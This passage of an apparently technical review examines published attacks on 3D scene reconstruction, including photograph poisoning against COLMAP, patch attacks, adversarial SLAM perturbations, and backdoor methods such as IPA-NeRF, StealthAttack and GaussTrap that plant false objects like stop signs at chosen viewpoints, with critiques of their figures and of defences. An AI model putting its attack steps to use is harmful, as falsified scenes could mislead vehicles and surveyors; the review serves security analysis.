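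The paper also offers a theorem about when SfM breaks down. It assumes that clean views of the same point have similar brightness changes, that descriptors move apart at least in proportion to those changes, that the chance of a match falls exponentially as they do, and that keypoints behave almost independently. If the attack pushes L past a threshold for all m image pairs that hold the model together, and each view has at least N keypoints, the stated result is

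Pr(failure) ≥ 1 − m exp(−½ ε² N p)

where p is the probability that a keypoint still matches and ε is a margin between 0 and 1 (not the perturbation budget). As printed, the bound runs the wrong way. With 10 critical pairs, 1,000 keypoints and a margin of 0.5, it puts the chance of failure above 99.99 per cent when a tenth of the keypoints match. When only a hundredth match, which ought to make failure more likely, the right-hand side is negative and guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues describe the theory as stylised, and the case for the attack rests on the experiments.

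Those experiments show a severe loss of usable photographs on three standard collections, one synthetic and two real.

| Test scenes | Photographs registered: clean | Photographs registered: poisoned | Keypoints triangulated: clean | Keypoints triangulated: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeRF-Synthetic | 98.7% | 28.5% | 52,300 | 12,400 |
| Mip-NeRF360 | 96.2% | 26.9% | 61,700 | 11,800 |
| Tanks and Temples | 93.5% | 24.3% | 73,600 | 13,700 |

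The number of 3D points fell by 85 per cent on the synthetic scenes and by 87 per cent on Tanks and Temples. On Tanks and Temples, random noise had little effect, leaving 91.2 per cent of photographs registered, and a version of the attack that targeted only pixel colours also had little effect. This suggests that the damage comes from mismatched brightness changes and not simply from lower image quality.

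In an auditorium scene, the number of registered photographs fell from 298 to 7, yet the reprojection error went down. The software computes that error only for the points that remain, so an operator who monitored only the error would think the model had improved.

The claim that people can't see the changes is less well supported. Small pixel changes had limited effect, and registration collapsed only when the allowed change exceeded about 12 on the 255-point scale. At the largest allowed change, the altered photographs had an average PSNR of 27.8 decibels against the originals over five scenes. Another test in the paper gives 22.3 decibels, but changes capped at 16 cannot lower PSNR below about 24.1, so at least one of that score and the stated cap is wrong.

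### The same damage in explicit and implicit scenes

Wang and colleagues then built three kinds of model from the poisoned Tanks and Temples photographs. The last column below converts the drop in decibels into an approximate increase in squared error.

| Reconstruction method | Storage | Clean PSNR | Poisoned PSNR | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP multi-view stereo | Explicit | 11.92 dB | 8.96 dB | 2.0 times |
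| Instant NGP, a fast NeRF | Implicit | 21.62 dB | 16.24 dB | 3.5 times |
| Mip-Splatting, a splat variant | Explicit | 23.93 dB | 17.63 dB | 4.3 times |

The paper describes a uniform fall of about 25 per cent, but a percentage change in a logarithmic score means little. The splat scenes lost the most quality. The stereo models were poor to begin with, so they had less to lose.

The abstract's main figure is a 25.1 per cent advantage in PSNR over an attack that treats each view separately, in transfers "such as 3DGS to NeRF". That figure comes from tests on Mip-Splatting, which is closely related to the splat program the team used to compute the attack. Poisoned scenes scored 17.63 decibels with the new attack and 23.53 with the single-view attack, compared with 23.93 for clean scenes. The single-view attack is a weak baseline because it did slightly less harm than random noise, which scored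 23.43. The new attack does transfer to a NeRF, where PSNR fell from 21.62 to 16.24, but the paper's comparison with the single-view attack does not cover that transfer.

Implicit storage cannot be the cause of this weakness, because COLMAP fails to register the photographs before any NeRF is trained, and two explicit methods fail along with the NeRF. A stricter experiment would fit the poisoned photographs using the correct poses, to separate the effect of bad positioning from that of the altered pixels. The colour-only version of the attack partly separates them, since it left registration almost intact and the splat scenes still reached 22.8 decibels.

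### A small patch in the corner

Whereas PoInit-of-View removes correct matches, *PatchPoison* (Wadekar, Bachina and colleagues, 2026) adds false ones by placing the same small checkerboard in the same corner of every photograph. It is meant to protect people who share photographs of a home or an object and do not want strangers to build a 3D model from them, but it would work equally well for a saboteur.

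The checkerboard produces many sharp keypoints that match almost perfectly from one photograph to the next. Because the patch never moves within the picture, x′ = x for each match. Such matches exactly satisfy the epipolar constraint for a camera that has not turned, whatever direction it moved in. When the camera has circled an object, the false matches all support the same wrong pose, and RANSAC may choose it if they outnumber the genuine ones.

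In tests by Wadekar and colleagues on synthetic images of 800 by 800 pixels, a patch of 12 by 12 pixels lowered the average PSNR of splat scenes from 32.96 to 18.06 decibels. They compared each rendering with the patched image, so even a perfect scene without the patch would score lower. However, a patch this small would account for only about 1 decibel of the drop, so nearly all of it must reflect real damage. Most renderings from the poisoned scenes were entirely black.

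The team varied the share of patched photographs, apparently using a larger patch, 100 pixels wide. PSNR was still 32.08 with 5 per cent of the photographs patched, but fell to 22.47 at 25 per cent, with large differences between scenes, and to 15.16 at 50 per cent. Like PoInit-of-View, the method requires the attacker to control a large part of the collection.

The evidence from real scenes is much weaker. With a patch an eighth as wide as the picture, renderings scored 21.50 decibels against the patched photographs, but the untouched originals scored only 21.10 against them. The patch's absence from the renderings could therefore account for their score by itself. Structural similarity scores do suggest some distortion, mainly with very large patches, and the paper shows visible damage in a scene with a bicycle. Wadekar and colleagues say the patch tends to blend into detailed natural backgrounds.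 A garden also supplies far more genuine keypoints than a toy on a plain background, which probably makes the correct camera pose easier to recover. These results give little reason to trust a 12-pixel patch to keep a real room private.

### Neural feature detectors in SLAM

Camera-based SLAM matches keypoints from frame to frame, and some systems use a neural network to find them. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested GCN-SLAM, which combines a neural keypoint detector with the conventional tracking and mapping code of ORB-SLAM2. They computed perturbations on an unrelated image classifier and added them to the camera images, so the attack needed no knowledge of the detector.

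The table shows results for five indoor recordings in which every frame was attacked. The budget ε is apparently on a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.10 would equal about 26 on the 255-point scale, well above the PoInit-of-View budget. A frame is lost when the system cannot estimate a pose for it.

| Recording | Frames lost: clean | Frames lost: ε = 0.05 | Frames lost: ε = 0.10 | Average position error: clean | Average position error: ε = 0.10 |
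|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0% | 75.7% | 75.8% | 0.21 m | 0.39 m |
| fr1_floor | 14.0% | 14.7% | 26.8% | 0.33 m | 0.47 m |
| fr1_desk | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.02 m | 0.04 m |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.04 m | 0.07 m |
| fr1_room | 0% | 0% | 38.5% | 0.16 m | 0.63 m |

The effect depended on the scene as well as the attack. In fr1_desk, where the camera moved gently among many objects, the system never lost track, even at ε = 0.30. In fr1_room, attacking only 39 per cent of the frames, chosen because the software was already slow on them, caused nearly the same position error as attacking every frame. Applying the perturbation to the depth images stopped the system from estimating any pose.

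The same images also disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a neural detector. At ε = 0.10 it lost 97 to 99 per cent of frames on three of the four recordings tested. Even without an attack, however, it lost 52 and 66 per cent of frames on two of those three.

These experiments do not show that neural detectors are weaker than hand-made ones, because Gkeka and colleagues did not run the same images through a hand-made detector or compare their perturbations with random noise of equal strength. Hand-made features have limits too. In tests with the *SLAM Adversarial Lab* framework (2026), ORB features, a widely used hand-made type, tracked stably in simulated rain of 50 millimetres an hour but failed completely at 200. With either type, the map is an ordinary list of 3D points, so implicit storage does not contribute to these failures.

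### Defences

Both photograph attacks succeeded against COLMAP even though it already rejects inconsistent matches. Stricter rejection is unlikely to stop PoInit-of-View, because discarding bad matches does not restore the good ones. Wang and colleagues propose more robust matching and pose estimation as future work.

PatchPoison looks easier to block. Schönberger and Frahm's 2016 design already included a check for watermarks and timestamps, which link unrelated photographs in the same way. The check drops an image pair if too large a share of its matches lie near the image borders and fit a simple shift, rotation or change of scale. This also discards the pair's genuine matches, so photographs could be left out of the reconstruction instead of being given wrong poses. A later COLMAP release added a more selective option that filters out points that stay still between images. An operator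 who spots the patch can also mask that corner, and according to COLMAP's manual, the software then extracts no features there. Wadekar and colleagues tested none of these measures.

A sudden fall in the share of registered photographs would be an easy-to-check warning sign in a planned survey, where nearly all of them should register. It would work less well for pictures collected from the internet. Schönberger and Frahm registered 21,000 of 75,000 photographs, or 28 per cent, for their showcase model of Rome, with no attacker involved.

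Independent position data could limit how far a false pose drifts. COLMAP can use GPS coordinates stored with the photographs, with a default uncertainty of one metre in each direction. GPS could expose a camera placed on the wrong street, but it is too coarse to replace matching. The person who uploads a photograph can also falsify its coordinates, as Slocum and colleagues did on Mapillary. Poses from a calibrated camera rig or a robot arm would be much harder to fake, and COLMAP can build a model from known poses. The papers on PatchPoison and on neural SLAM test neither kind of position data.

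Replacing SIFT with learned features or matchers, which COLMAP now offers as options, is also unproven as a defence. Skipping SfM does not remove the problem either. In *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2025) placed a printed disc under real objects, and the share of camera pairs that DUSt3R oriented to within 15 degrees fell from 100 per cent to zero.

*Characterizing Detectability in 3DGS Poisoning* (Bui-Huynh, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) tested automated detectors at each stage of splat reconstruction, though its benchmark does not include PoInit-of-View or PatchPoison. Four programs that look for geometric disagreement between photographs scored an AUROC of 0.43 to 0.59 overall, close to chance. The best detector for the sparse point cloud reached 0.77 on an attack that plants false points there, but at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of poisoned scenes,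 it also flagged 89 per cent of clean ones.

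## Altering a scene stored in neural network weights

An attacker can falsify a scene even when the camera positions are correct, by interfering while software fits the model to the photographs. To find a false stop sign in a NeRF, someone must query the network at the right point and, because colour varies with viewing direction, from the right angle.

### Searching a scene without a list

In *On the Effectiveness of Weight-Encoded Neural Implicit 3D Shapes*, Davies, Nowrouzezahrai and Jacobson (2020) stored 3D objects in networks of only 7,553 weights each. Each network takes a point x and returns f(x), its distance to the nearest surface, which is negative inside the object. The surface is where f(x) = 0. No single weight corresponds to a part such as a leg or a handle. To draw the object, software moves along each line of sight by the distance the network returns, and repeats this until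 the distance is almost zero.

A NeRF returns the density at a point but not the distance to the next surface, so a search has to sample the whole space. Checking a stretch of street 100 metres long, 20 metres wide and 10 metres high at points 10 centimetres apart takes 20 million density queries, which is manageable. Checking the colours as well, in directions 5 degrees apart, takes about 1,650 queries at each point, or 33 billion in all. The search could still miss an image visible only from a narrower angle.

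A formula shows why a clean edit is hard. If θ stands for the weights and Δθ for a small change to them, the output at point x changes by roughly

ΔF(x) ≈ ∇F(x) · Δθ

where ∇F(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at x. To erase only the stop sign, an attacker needs a Δθ that makes this product large at the sign and close to zero everywhere else. The difficulty varies with the design, because some faster NeRFs keep much of the scene in grid-like arrays and pass the result through a small network. A change to one array entry affects only part of the scene.

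Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Single-Event Upsets in 3D Gaussian Splatting Rendering*, studied the corresponding problem in splats by flipping single bits in four stored scenes more than 3.8 million times. Most flips had no visible effect, since each splat covers a small part of the picture. The worst flips reversed the sign of a splat's stored size, enlarging the splat until it covered up to 75.7 per cent of the frame. Every number in a splat file has a known meaning and a normal range, so they could force stray values back into the range found in the clean scene. This cut the worst case to 11.7 per cent, which is still above the 1 per cent threshold they use for catastrophic errors.

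An operator could also impose ranges on NeRF weights, but checking that each weight looks ordinary doesn't show what the scene contains. Inspecting the renderings isn't a reliable check either. *StegaNeRF* (2023) describes a way to hide recoverable information in a NeRF's renderings with almost no visible change.

### Wrong shapes that fit the photographs

View-dependent colour allows a model to reproduce all its training photographs with the wrong geometry. Zhang, Riegler and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF++*, explain how. Take any wrong surface, follow the line of sight from every pixel until it meets that surface, and give the point the pixel's colour in that direction only:

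c(x̂, d) = C

Here C is the pixel's colour, d is the direction of its ray and x̂ is the point where the ray meets the wrong surface. The model then reproduces every photograph exactly. Two cameras may view the same false point, but from different directions, so the colours don't conflict.

Suppose the survey car takes two photographs one metre apart, and the model contains a false surface five metres away. One point on that surface lies in front of the red stop sign in the first photograph and a grey wall in the second. The model can match both photographs if that point looks red from one direction and grey from another about 11 degrees away. Researchers call this the shape-radiance ambiguity. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in View-Dependent Radiance Fields* (2022) illustrates it with a single false point that matches the images from three cameras.

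Zhang, Riegler and colleagues demonstrated the problem by forcing a NeRF to represent a toy bulldozer as a sphere. The network reproduced its 50 training images very well, but the images it rendered from new viewpoints were badly wrong.

A normally trained NeRF usually avoids this. On a wrong surface, colours must change sharply with viewing direction, and the standard network represents such changes poorly because it receives the direction late and in coarse form. To test this explanation, the team built a version that treats position and direction alike. On three real scenes, PSNR fell by 2.2 to 4.9 decibels for new viewpoints between the training cameras and by 2.2 to 6.8 decibels for those beyond them.

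The ambiguity therefore comes from view-dependent colour, which splats also have. In this case, the structure of the neural network partly protects against the ambiguity, but only by biasing the fit towards smooth colours. The fitting software never checks the shape itself.

### A false picture at one viewpoint

IPA-NeRF, the attack that Jiang and colleagues published in 2024, makes a NeRF show a chosen false picture from one viewpoint and the true scene from everywhere else. They describe it as the first study of backdoor attacks on NeRF. Earlier work had used a secret viewpoint to hide a message, but reading the message took a separate decoder network. With IPA-NeRF, anyone who renders the scene from the target viewpoint gets the false picture. The aim is

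minimise ‖I(F, v′) − B‖², subject to Σ ‖I(F, v) − I(v)‖² ≤ ξ

where I(F, v) is the picture that network F renders from viewpoint v, I(v) is the true photograph, v′ is the target viewpoint and B is the false picture. The sum covers all the other training viewpoints, and ξ is a small allowance for error.

The attack is a two-level optimisation, in which one training process produces the data for another. In each cycle, it copies the victim's network and trains the copy for 10 steps to show the false picture at the target. It then renders the training viewpoints from the copy and transfers the results to the training photographs, keeping every pixel within 32 of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255. The victim then trains on these altered photographs for 200 steps. The main tests ran 1,000 cycles.

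The published algorithm excludes the target viewpoint from the victim's training. The victim therefore learns the false picture only from traces in the surrounding photographs, and never trains on a true photograph that would contradict it.

A budget of 32 is large, since a photograph altered by the full amount at every pixel would have a PSNR of only 18 decibels against the original. Jiang and colleagues describe the actual changes as small and sparse but don't give a PSNR for the altered photographs. The attack may not need a budget this large. On a toy bulldozer, a budget of 16 gave nearly the same quality at the target (25.3 decibels, compared with 25.2) and a better score at test viewpoints (29.7, compared with 28.1). With a budget of 8, the scores were 24.0 at the target and 26.6 at test viewpoints.

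The main experiments used eight synthetic objects, each with 100 training images and 200 test images. The averages below are PSNR in decibels.

| False picture | At the target, compared with the false picture | At test viewpoints, compared with the true scene | At neighbouring viewpoints, compared with a clean NeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 25.1 | 26.9 | 22.4 |
| "Starry" | 19.3 | 26.1 | 19.4 |

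The illusion of the Earth was fairly faithful, and the other one much less so. The abstract's claim that the attack works without affecting other views is too strong, because the attack roughly doubled the squared error at the test viewpoints, where a clean NeRF scored 29.8 decibels. The comparison is also flawed, since the poisoned networks matched the original training images better than the clean network did, at 32.3 decibels with the Earth compared with 30.9. Poisoning should not improve that match, so the clean and poisoned runs may have differed in some other way.

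### Keeping the illusion narrow

An illusion at one viewpoint spills over to its neighbours, because all viewpoints share the same density and the network's colours tend to change smoothly. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this with an angle constraint. While the copied network learns the false picture, an extra term penalises it for departing from the true scene at nearby viewpoints:

Σ ‖I(F′, v) − I(v)‖²

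where F′ is the copy and the sum covers eight viewpoints around the target for each chosen angle. The default angles are 13 and 15 degrees. The dataset has no photographs from these places, so the team rendered substitutes from a fully trained clean NeRF. An attacker in the same position would have to build an honest model of the scene first.

The team compared different constraints on the toy bulldozer, again with the Earth as the false picture.

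| Constrained angles | PSNR at the target | PSNR at test viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 dB | 26.3 dB |
| 3° | 24.0 dB | 26.4 dB |
| 9° | 25.7 dB | 27.9 dB |
| 15° | 24.7 dB | 25.5 dB |
| 13° and 15° | 25.2 dB | 28.1 dB |
| Every odd angle from 3° to 15° | 24.6 dB | 26.9 dB |

The constraint lowers the score at the target by 0.2 to 1.9 decibels. Its effect on the rest of the scene is inconsistent. The default pair raised the test score by 1.8 decibels, but constraining 15 degrees alone lowered it by 0.8. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there is only one object and one result for each setting.

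The constraint is mainly meant to protect neighbouring views, and the evidence that it does so is mostly visual. Pictures in Jiang and colleagues' appendix show the illusion over a much smaller range of angles with the constraint than without it, but the researchers give no PSNR for neighbouring views in the unconstrained version. Among the constrained versions, quality was highest at the constrained angle and fell on either side, most steeply towards the target.

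A camera circling an object at a distance of 10 metres travels about 2.3 metres over 13 degrees. A robot might therefore pass through the affected zone quickly, but a parked vehicle or a fixed inspection point could stay inside it.

### Scanned objects and real roads

The next tests used scans of four household objects, with 34 training images each. From the target viewpoint, a toy appeared as a cat, a box as a gun, a bottle as a pan and a bag as an apple. Jiang and colleagues also inserted a hot dog, a car, people and a signpost into real scenes, using two later NeRF variants, Nerfacto and Instant-NGP. They show all these results as pictures, without PSNR scores.

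The same is true of the two road scenes. In one, the attack altered a traffic sign, which is a stop sign in the paper's introduction but a "no passing" sign changed to "no parking" in the experimental section. In the other, the attack made a car appear on the road at the target viewpoint. The car test ran without the angle constraint, so it doesn't show how narrow a range of viewing angles the attack can limit an illusion to on a road. Neither test connected the scene to a vehicle.

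The team tested whether the illusions would deceive object-detection software by giving five detectors a rendering from the target viewpoint in each of four real scenes.

| Inserted object | Detectors that reported it |
|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 of 5 |
| Hot dog | 3 of 5 |
| Person | 2 of 5 |
| Car | 1 of 5 |

The stop sign is the most relevant case for driving and was also the most convincing. The detectors that missed the car reported benches, a vase, a cow and a bear instead.

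*StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) independently reran IPA-NeRF on three collections of real scenes and produced much weaker illusions than the original results. It measured PSNR over the false object alone.

| Test scenes | Nerfacto: false object | Nerfacto: other views | Instant-NGP: false object | Instant-NGP: other views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 16.0 dB | 21.9 dB | 17.6 dB | 20.0 dB |
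| Tanks and Temples | 13.5 dB | 23.9 dB | 16.1 dB | 20.3 dB |
| Free | 13.9 dB | 20.3 dB | 18.9 dB | 20.4 dB |

Unattacked splat scenes scored 12.0 to 13.2 decibels when compared with the same false objects, so the illusion in Nerfacto was sometimes barely present. In one indoor scene, the attack also lowered quality at most viewing angles within 20 degrees of the target, even though Ke and colleagues kept the default angle constraint. The illusion was even weaker when they adapted the method to splats.

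These results may understate IPA-NeRF's performance. Ke and colleagues were presenting a rival attack, and they used half as many training steps for these NeRF variants as Jiang's team had. They also list no scores for clean NeRFs, so it is unclear how much of the low quality at other viewpoints comes from the attack. Still, theirs are the only PSNR figures for IPA-NeRF on real scenes, and they are well below the figures for synthetic scenes.

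### The access that IPA-NeRF needs

Jiang and colleagues describe their method as adding small perturbations only to the training set, but an attacker could not carry out the published algorithm just by uploading altered photographs and waiting. At the start of every cycle, the attack copies the victim's current weights and adjusts the photographs to suit them. It did this 1,000 times during one training run on the synthetic objects and 150 times on the real scenes.

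The attacker must be able to read the weights and replace the photographs throughout training, whether from inside the training software or by some other means. A contributor to a shared map doesn't have this access. An attacker with that much control has little need for a pixel budget, because they could make the software train directly on the false picture and leave the stored photographs untouched. The budget would matter more if someone else were inspecting the photographs during training.

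A fairer test of ordinary poisoning would be to train a new NeRF, with different starting weights, on the final set of altered photographs and see whether the illusion appears. Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test. Their experiments show that a NeRF can hold a false view alongside a mostly correct scene, but not that a fixed set of slightly altered photographs is enough to produce that view.

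### Deforming photographs to prevent reconstruction

An earlier attack did use a fixed dataset, but it was meant only to ruin the scene. In *Shielding the Unseen*, Wu, Feng and Huang (2023) wanted to stop strangers from building 3D models from people's published photographs. Their method bends each picture slightly by moving its pixels, and leaves the colours largely unchanged. They chose this because a NeRF depends on the spatial relationships between views, and because changing the colours directly would lower PSNR even if the reconstruction worked.

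This method also has two levels. The team trained a NeRF on the deformed photographs for 10 steps, then adjusted the deformation to increase the difference between the NeRF's renderings and the original photographs. They repeated this cycle 2,500 times, which took about six hours per scene on one professional graphics card. A cap ρ limits how far each pixel may move.

They computed the deformations on TensoRF, a fast NeRF variant, with ρ set to 10. They then used the finished photographs to train other models.

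| Model and test scenes | Clean photographs | Deformed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| TensoRF, 8 scenes | 26.7 dB | 20.0 dB |
| TensoRF, 21 scenes | 22.2 dB | 18.7 dB |
| Original NeRF, 8 scenes | 26.5 dB | 16.4 dB |

The attack degraded the original NeRF more than the model it was designed on, with about ten times the squared error. It also degraded a network pretrained on many scenes. An attacker could therefore prepare the photographs without knowing which NeRF the victim would use. Smaller movements, with ρ set to 1, still lowered PSNR in a scene of flowers from 28.6 to 24.5.

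Wu and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fitting process, since a loss that compares individual pixels trains the network to reproduce every small distortion. Errors in the camera positions may also have contributed, because the team estimated those positions by running COLMAP on the deformed photographs before training the NeRF. They didn't repeat the test with the correct positions, so the experiment can't show that storing a scene in weights makes it easier to ruin.

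### Random damage to the weights

Weights can also change after training, through transmission errors, compression or faulty hardware. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Robustness of Implicit Neural Representations Against Weight Perturbations* that small random changes can do serious damage. They trained each network to store a single photograph by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. Setting a random 0.1 per cent of the weights to zero left three test photographs with PSNRs of only 13.5 to 18.6 decibels.

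To make the networks more robust, the team added a penalty to the usual training loss L:

L_robust = L(θ) + λ ‖∇L(θ)‖

The gradient ∇L measures how quickly the loss changes as the weights change, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a small change Δθ, the loss rises by at most about ‖∇L‖ ‖Δθ‖, so a smaller gradient should mean less damage.

On the three photographs, the new loss improved PSNR over ordinary training by 2.9 to 5.1 decibels when some weights were zero, and by about 2 decibels when random noise was added to all the weights. The headline gain of up to 7.5 decibels comes from a medical CT image, on which the robust network scored 2.8 decibels lower than the ordinary one when the weights were undamaged. For a sound recording, the largest gain was 2.9 decibels, and the drop with undamaged weights was 8.0 decibels.

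The explanation for these gains is doubtful. Training with the penalty requires the gradient of ‖∇L‖, which is H∇L / ‖∇L‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Zhou and colleagues' derivation leaves out H. Without it, the extra term points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient and only makes each training step larger. If their software follows the printed formula, the improvement must have another cause.

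The study covered images, sound and video, not NeRF scenes, and all the damage was random. Random changes degrade the output as a whole. An attacker who wants to remove one stop sign would choose changes that cancel out everywhere else, and could make them as large as necessary. Robust training that limits the effect of small random changes does not guarantee protection against such an attack. Neither Jiang's team nor Wu's tested a direct edit to a finished NeRF, since both worked through the training process.

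A cryptographic signature would expose any change to a finished file, random or deliberate, whether the file holds a NeRF or a road map. It would not detect that a scene was already false when its maker signed it.

### Checks for a false view

The most direct check is to compare the rendering with a real photograph taken from the same viewpoint and not used in the fitting. Jiang and colleagues' measurements resemble this check, but they already knew where the illusion was, whereas an inspector would have to search for it. Around a single object, about 120 viewpoints spaced 13 degrees apart cover the upper hemisphere at one distance. A street has far more possible camera positions, and most of them have no photograph.

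The inspector should also look at the worst individual view, because a drop from 27 to 10 decibels in one of 200 test views lowers the average by less than 0.1 decibels.

Another option is to train a second NeRF on the archived original photographs, using software from a separate source, and compare the two scenes. This should expose IPA-NeRF if the attacker altered only the images inside the training process. It wouldn't expose photographs deformed before they reached the archive, as in Wu and colleagues' attack, because both models would be trained on them. None of the NeRF teams tried this defence.

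One can also inspect the geometry separately from the colours. *Addressing the Shape-Radiance Ambiguity* converts a NeRF's density into a mesh, which reveals errors on surfaces whose colour varies strongly with direction. A mesh should reveal an illusion made of opaque matter floating near the camera, but it would look normal if the illusion consisted only of false colours on a correct surface. Fang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method*, render pictures from the density field alone and use them to improve the geometry. A large difference between such a picture and the NeRF's usual rendering could point to false colours. Both methods are meant to improve reconstruction, and neither has a published test against IPA-NeRF. Jiang and colleagues show only rendered pictures, so it isn't clear whether their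 illusions lie mainly in the density or in the colours.

Cleaning the photographs before fitting has been tested more on splats than on NeRFs. *RemedyGS* (2026) detects and restores poisoned images, and reports success even against attacks adapted to the defence. For NeRF, Jiang and colleagues suggest two measures as future work: random smoothing, which adds noise to reduce the effect of small perturbations, and differential privacy, which limits any one training example's influence on the result. Both would act on the photographs before training, so malicious training code could alter the images again afterwards.

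## False objects in Gaussian splat scenes

IPA-NeRF, the method that planted false pictures in NeRFs, mostly fails on splats. Ke and colleagues adapted it to splatting in 2025 as IPA-Splat and tested it on three collections of real scenes. It raised the PSNR of the false object by only 0.02, 0.28 and 0.60 decibels over unattacked splat scenes, so the object was essentially absent. Quality at other viewpoints still fell by about 2.1 decibels.

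This is the most direct comparison so far of implicit and explicit scenes under the same kind of attack. In *GaussTrap*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap when they combined IPA-NeRF with splatting on the eight synthetic objects from the original tests. At the target viewpoint, the picture of the Earth scored 14.1 decibels, compared with 25.1 in Jiang's NeRFs, and the "Starry" picture scored 5.3, compared with 19.3.

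### Why the false object disappears

Ke's team attribute the failure to multi-view consistency and adaptive density control. The same splats must match every photograph of a spot, so an object that appears in only one photograph conflicts with the rest. If a scene has 200 photographs and the software fits one at random in each of 30,000 steps, it fits the altered photograph about 150 times. In the remaining steps, fitting the other photographs moves the splats back towards the true scene, and adaptive density control adds new splats mainly where the reconstruction still differs from those photographs.

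This can't be the whole explanation, because a NeRF also has to fit all its photographs with one shared density. Where the splats start probably matters too. They grow from the sparse point cloud, which has no points in the empty air between a camera and a wall, so there is nothing there to clone. A NeRF has no starting points, so fitting can raise the density anywhere along a ray.

View-dependent colour can't make a splat on a wall look bright red to one camera and grey to another a few degrees away, because even the finest of the four spherical harmonic bands takes about 60 degrees to go from brightest to darkest.

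### Planting splats in empty space

StealthAttack, the method that Ke and colleagues propose instead, supplies the missing starting points. The attacker first builds an honest splat scene from the photographs, divides it into a grid of cells and adds up the opacity of the splats in each cell. Smoothing these totals gives an estimate of how full the scene is at any point x:

f(x) = (1/|S|) Σ K(x − c(s)) ρ(s)

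Here S is the set of cells, c(s) is the centre of cell s, ρ(s) is its total opacity, and K is a bell-shaped weight that shrinks with distance. For each pixel of the false object, the attack follows a ray from the target camera and picks the emptiest point on it:

x_min = the x that minimises f(x), where x = C + t d and t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max

C is the camera's position and d is the direction of the ray. The search starts a short way from the lens and stops at the real surface, because anything behind it would be hidden. The attack adds a point there in the colour of the pixel and pastes the false object into the target photograph.

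For example, to put a red car in front of the shop window, the attack would scatter red points between the target camera and the glass. The best places are outside the other cameras' fields of view or hidden from them by an object, such as the blue van. However, the formula only measures emptiness, so open air in the middle of the street also qualifies, even though many cameras face it.

A second component weakens the agreement between photographs. During training, the attack adds random noise to every photograph except the target, with a strength that falls steadily to zero:

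σ(t) = σ₀ (1 − t/T)

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and σ₀ is the initial strength. The main tests used σ₀ = 100, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Early on, the true photographs are too noisy to agree closely, and later they become clean enough to restore the rest of the scene.

The full attack produced clear illusions in all three collections. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

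| Test scenes and view | No attack | IPA-Splat | StealthAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mip-NeRF 360, false object | 13.2 | 13.2 | 27.0 |
| Mip-NeRF 360, other views | 29.5 | 27.4 | 27.8 |
| Tanks and Temples, false object | 13.2 | 13.4 | 21.3 |
| Tanks and Temples, other views | 30.6 | 28.5 | 27.6 |
| Free, false object | 12.0 | 12.6 | 26.7 |
| Free, other views | 26.8 | 24.7 | 25.3 |

In one indoor scene, the damage was mostly confined to viewpoints within five degrees of the target. The method could also plant false objects at up to four viewpoints at once, with little loss of quality.

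StealthAttack worked less well where many cameras covered the same space. On the Free collection, its false object scored 29.9 decibels at the least-covered viewpoints and 17.5 at the most-covered ones. IPA-NeRF scored slightly higher at the most-covered viewpoints, with 18.0 decibels, though on Instant-NGP rather than splats. Ke and colleagues nevertheless describe StealthAttack's results as consistently superior.

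### What the comparison can establish

The team also tested the components separately on seven Mip-NeRF 360 scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the false object scored above 25 decibels and other views lost no more than 3 decibels.

| Changes made | False object | Other views | Successful scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target photograph only | 13.2 dB | 29.5 dB | 0 of 7 |
| Photograph and noise | 13.3 dB | 27.8 dB | 0 of 7 |
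| Photograph and planted points | 26.0 dB | 29.4 dB | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.0 dB | 27.8 dB | 7 of 7 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the planted points. Noise alone did not help, which is evidence against multi-view consistency being the main obstacle, although random noise averages out over many photographs and may not weaken consistency much. Using noise together with the planted points improved the false object by 1 decibel but reduced quality elsewhere by 1.6 decibels.

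The exact placement seems to matter little. When the team varied the smoothing distance in K by a factor of 100, the false object's score changed by only 0.15 decibels. They didn't try placing points at random depths, a test that would show whether the density estimate is necessary.

Explicit storage alone therefore doesn't explain why IPA-Splat failed. Once someone alters the initial point cloud, splats reproduce the illusion better than the NeRFs in the same study did. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the two kinds of scene differ in how they start, add detail and represent colour. Ke's team placed separate limits on changes to the splats' positions, colours, sizes, rotations and opacities, which may have weakened IPA-Splat. A fairer test would start the splats from random points throughout the scene, so that both models had something to adjust in the empty space.

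Planting points requires control of one photograph and of the point cloud between positioning and fitting, so an attacker who can only upload photographs can't do it. The noise version also requires a change to the training process.

### A false view built into a published scene

GaussTrap needs full control of training, but its victim only has to download a finished scene. Hong and colleagues imagine a user who can't afford to reconstruct a large area and takes a free model from a public repository. The paper's latest version, from August 2026, describes three stages that repeat 2,500 times:

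- In the injection stage, the software trains for 25 steps on the target viewpoint alone, with the false picture as its reference.
- In the stabilisation stage, it trains for 5 steps on viewpoints slightly to the side, using pictures from an honest splat scene as references. This keeps the illusion from spreading.
- In the restoration stage, it returns to the original photographs to repair the rest of the scene. The paper gives the length of this stage as 5 steps in one place and 25 in another.

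The team propose that the attack works through adaptive density control. The false picture causes a large error at the target viewpoint, so the software splits and clones splats there, as it would to capture missing detail. This should produce a cloud of tiny splats that form the false picture from one direction and are hard to notice from others.

The scores in the table below are PSNR values in decibels. The target score compares the rendering with the false picture, the neighbouring score with a clean splat scene, and the test score with real photographs.

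| Test scenes | Attack | Target | Neighbouring views | Test views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic objects, Earth picture | StealthAttack | 17.8 | 17.3 | 17.7 |
| Synthetic objects, Earth picture | GaussTrap | 40.9 | 30.8 | 28.0 |
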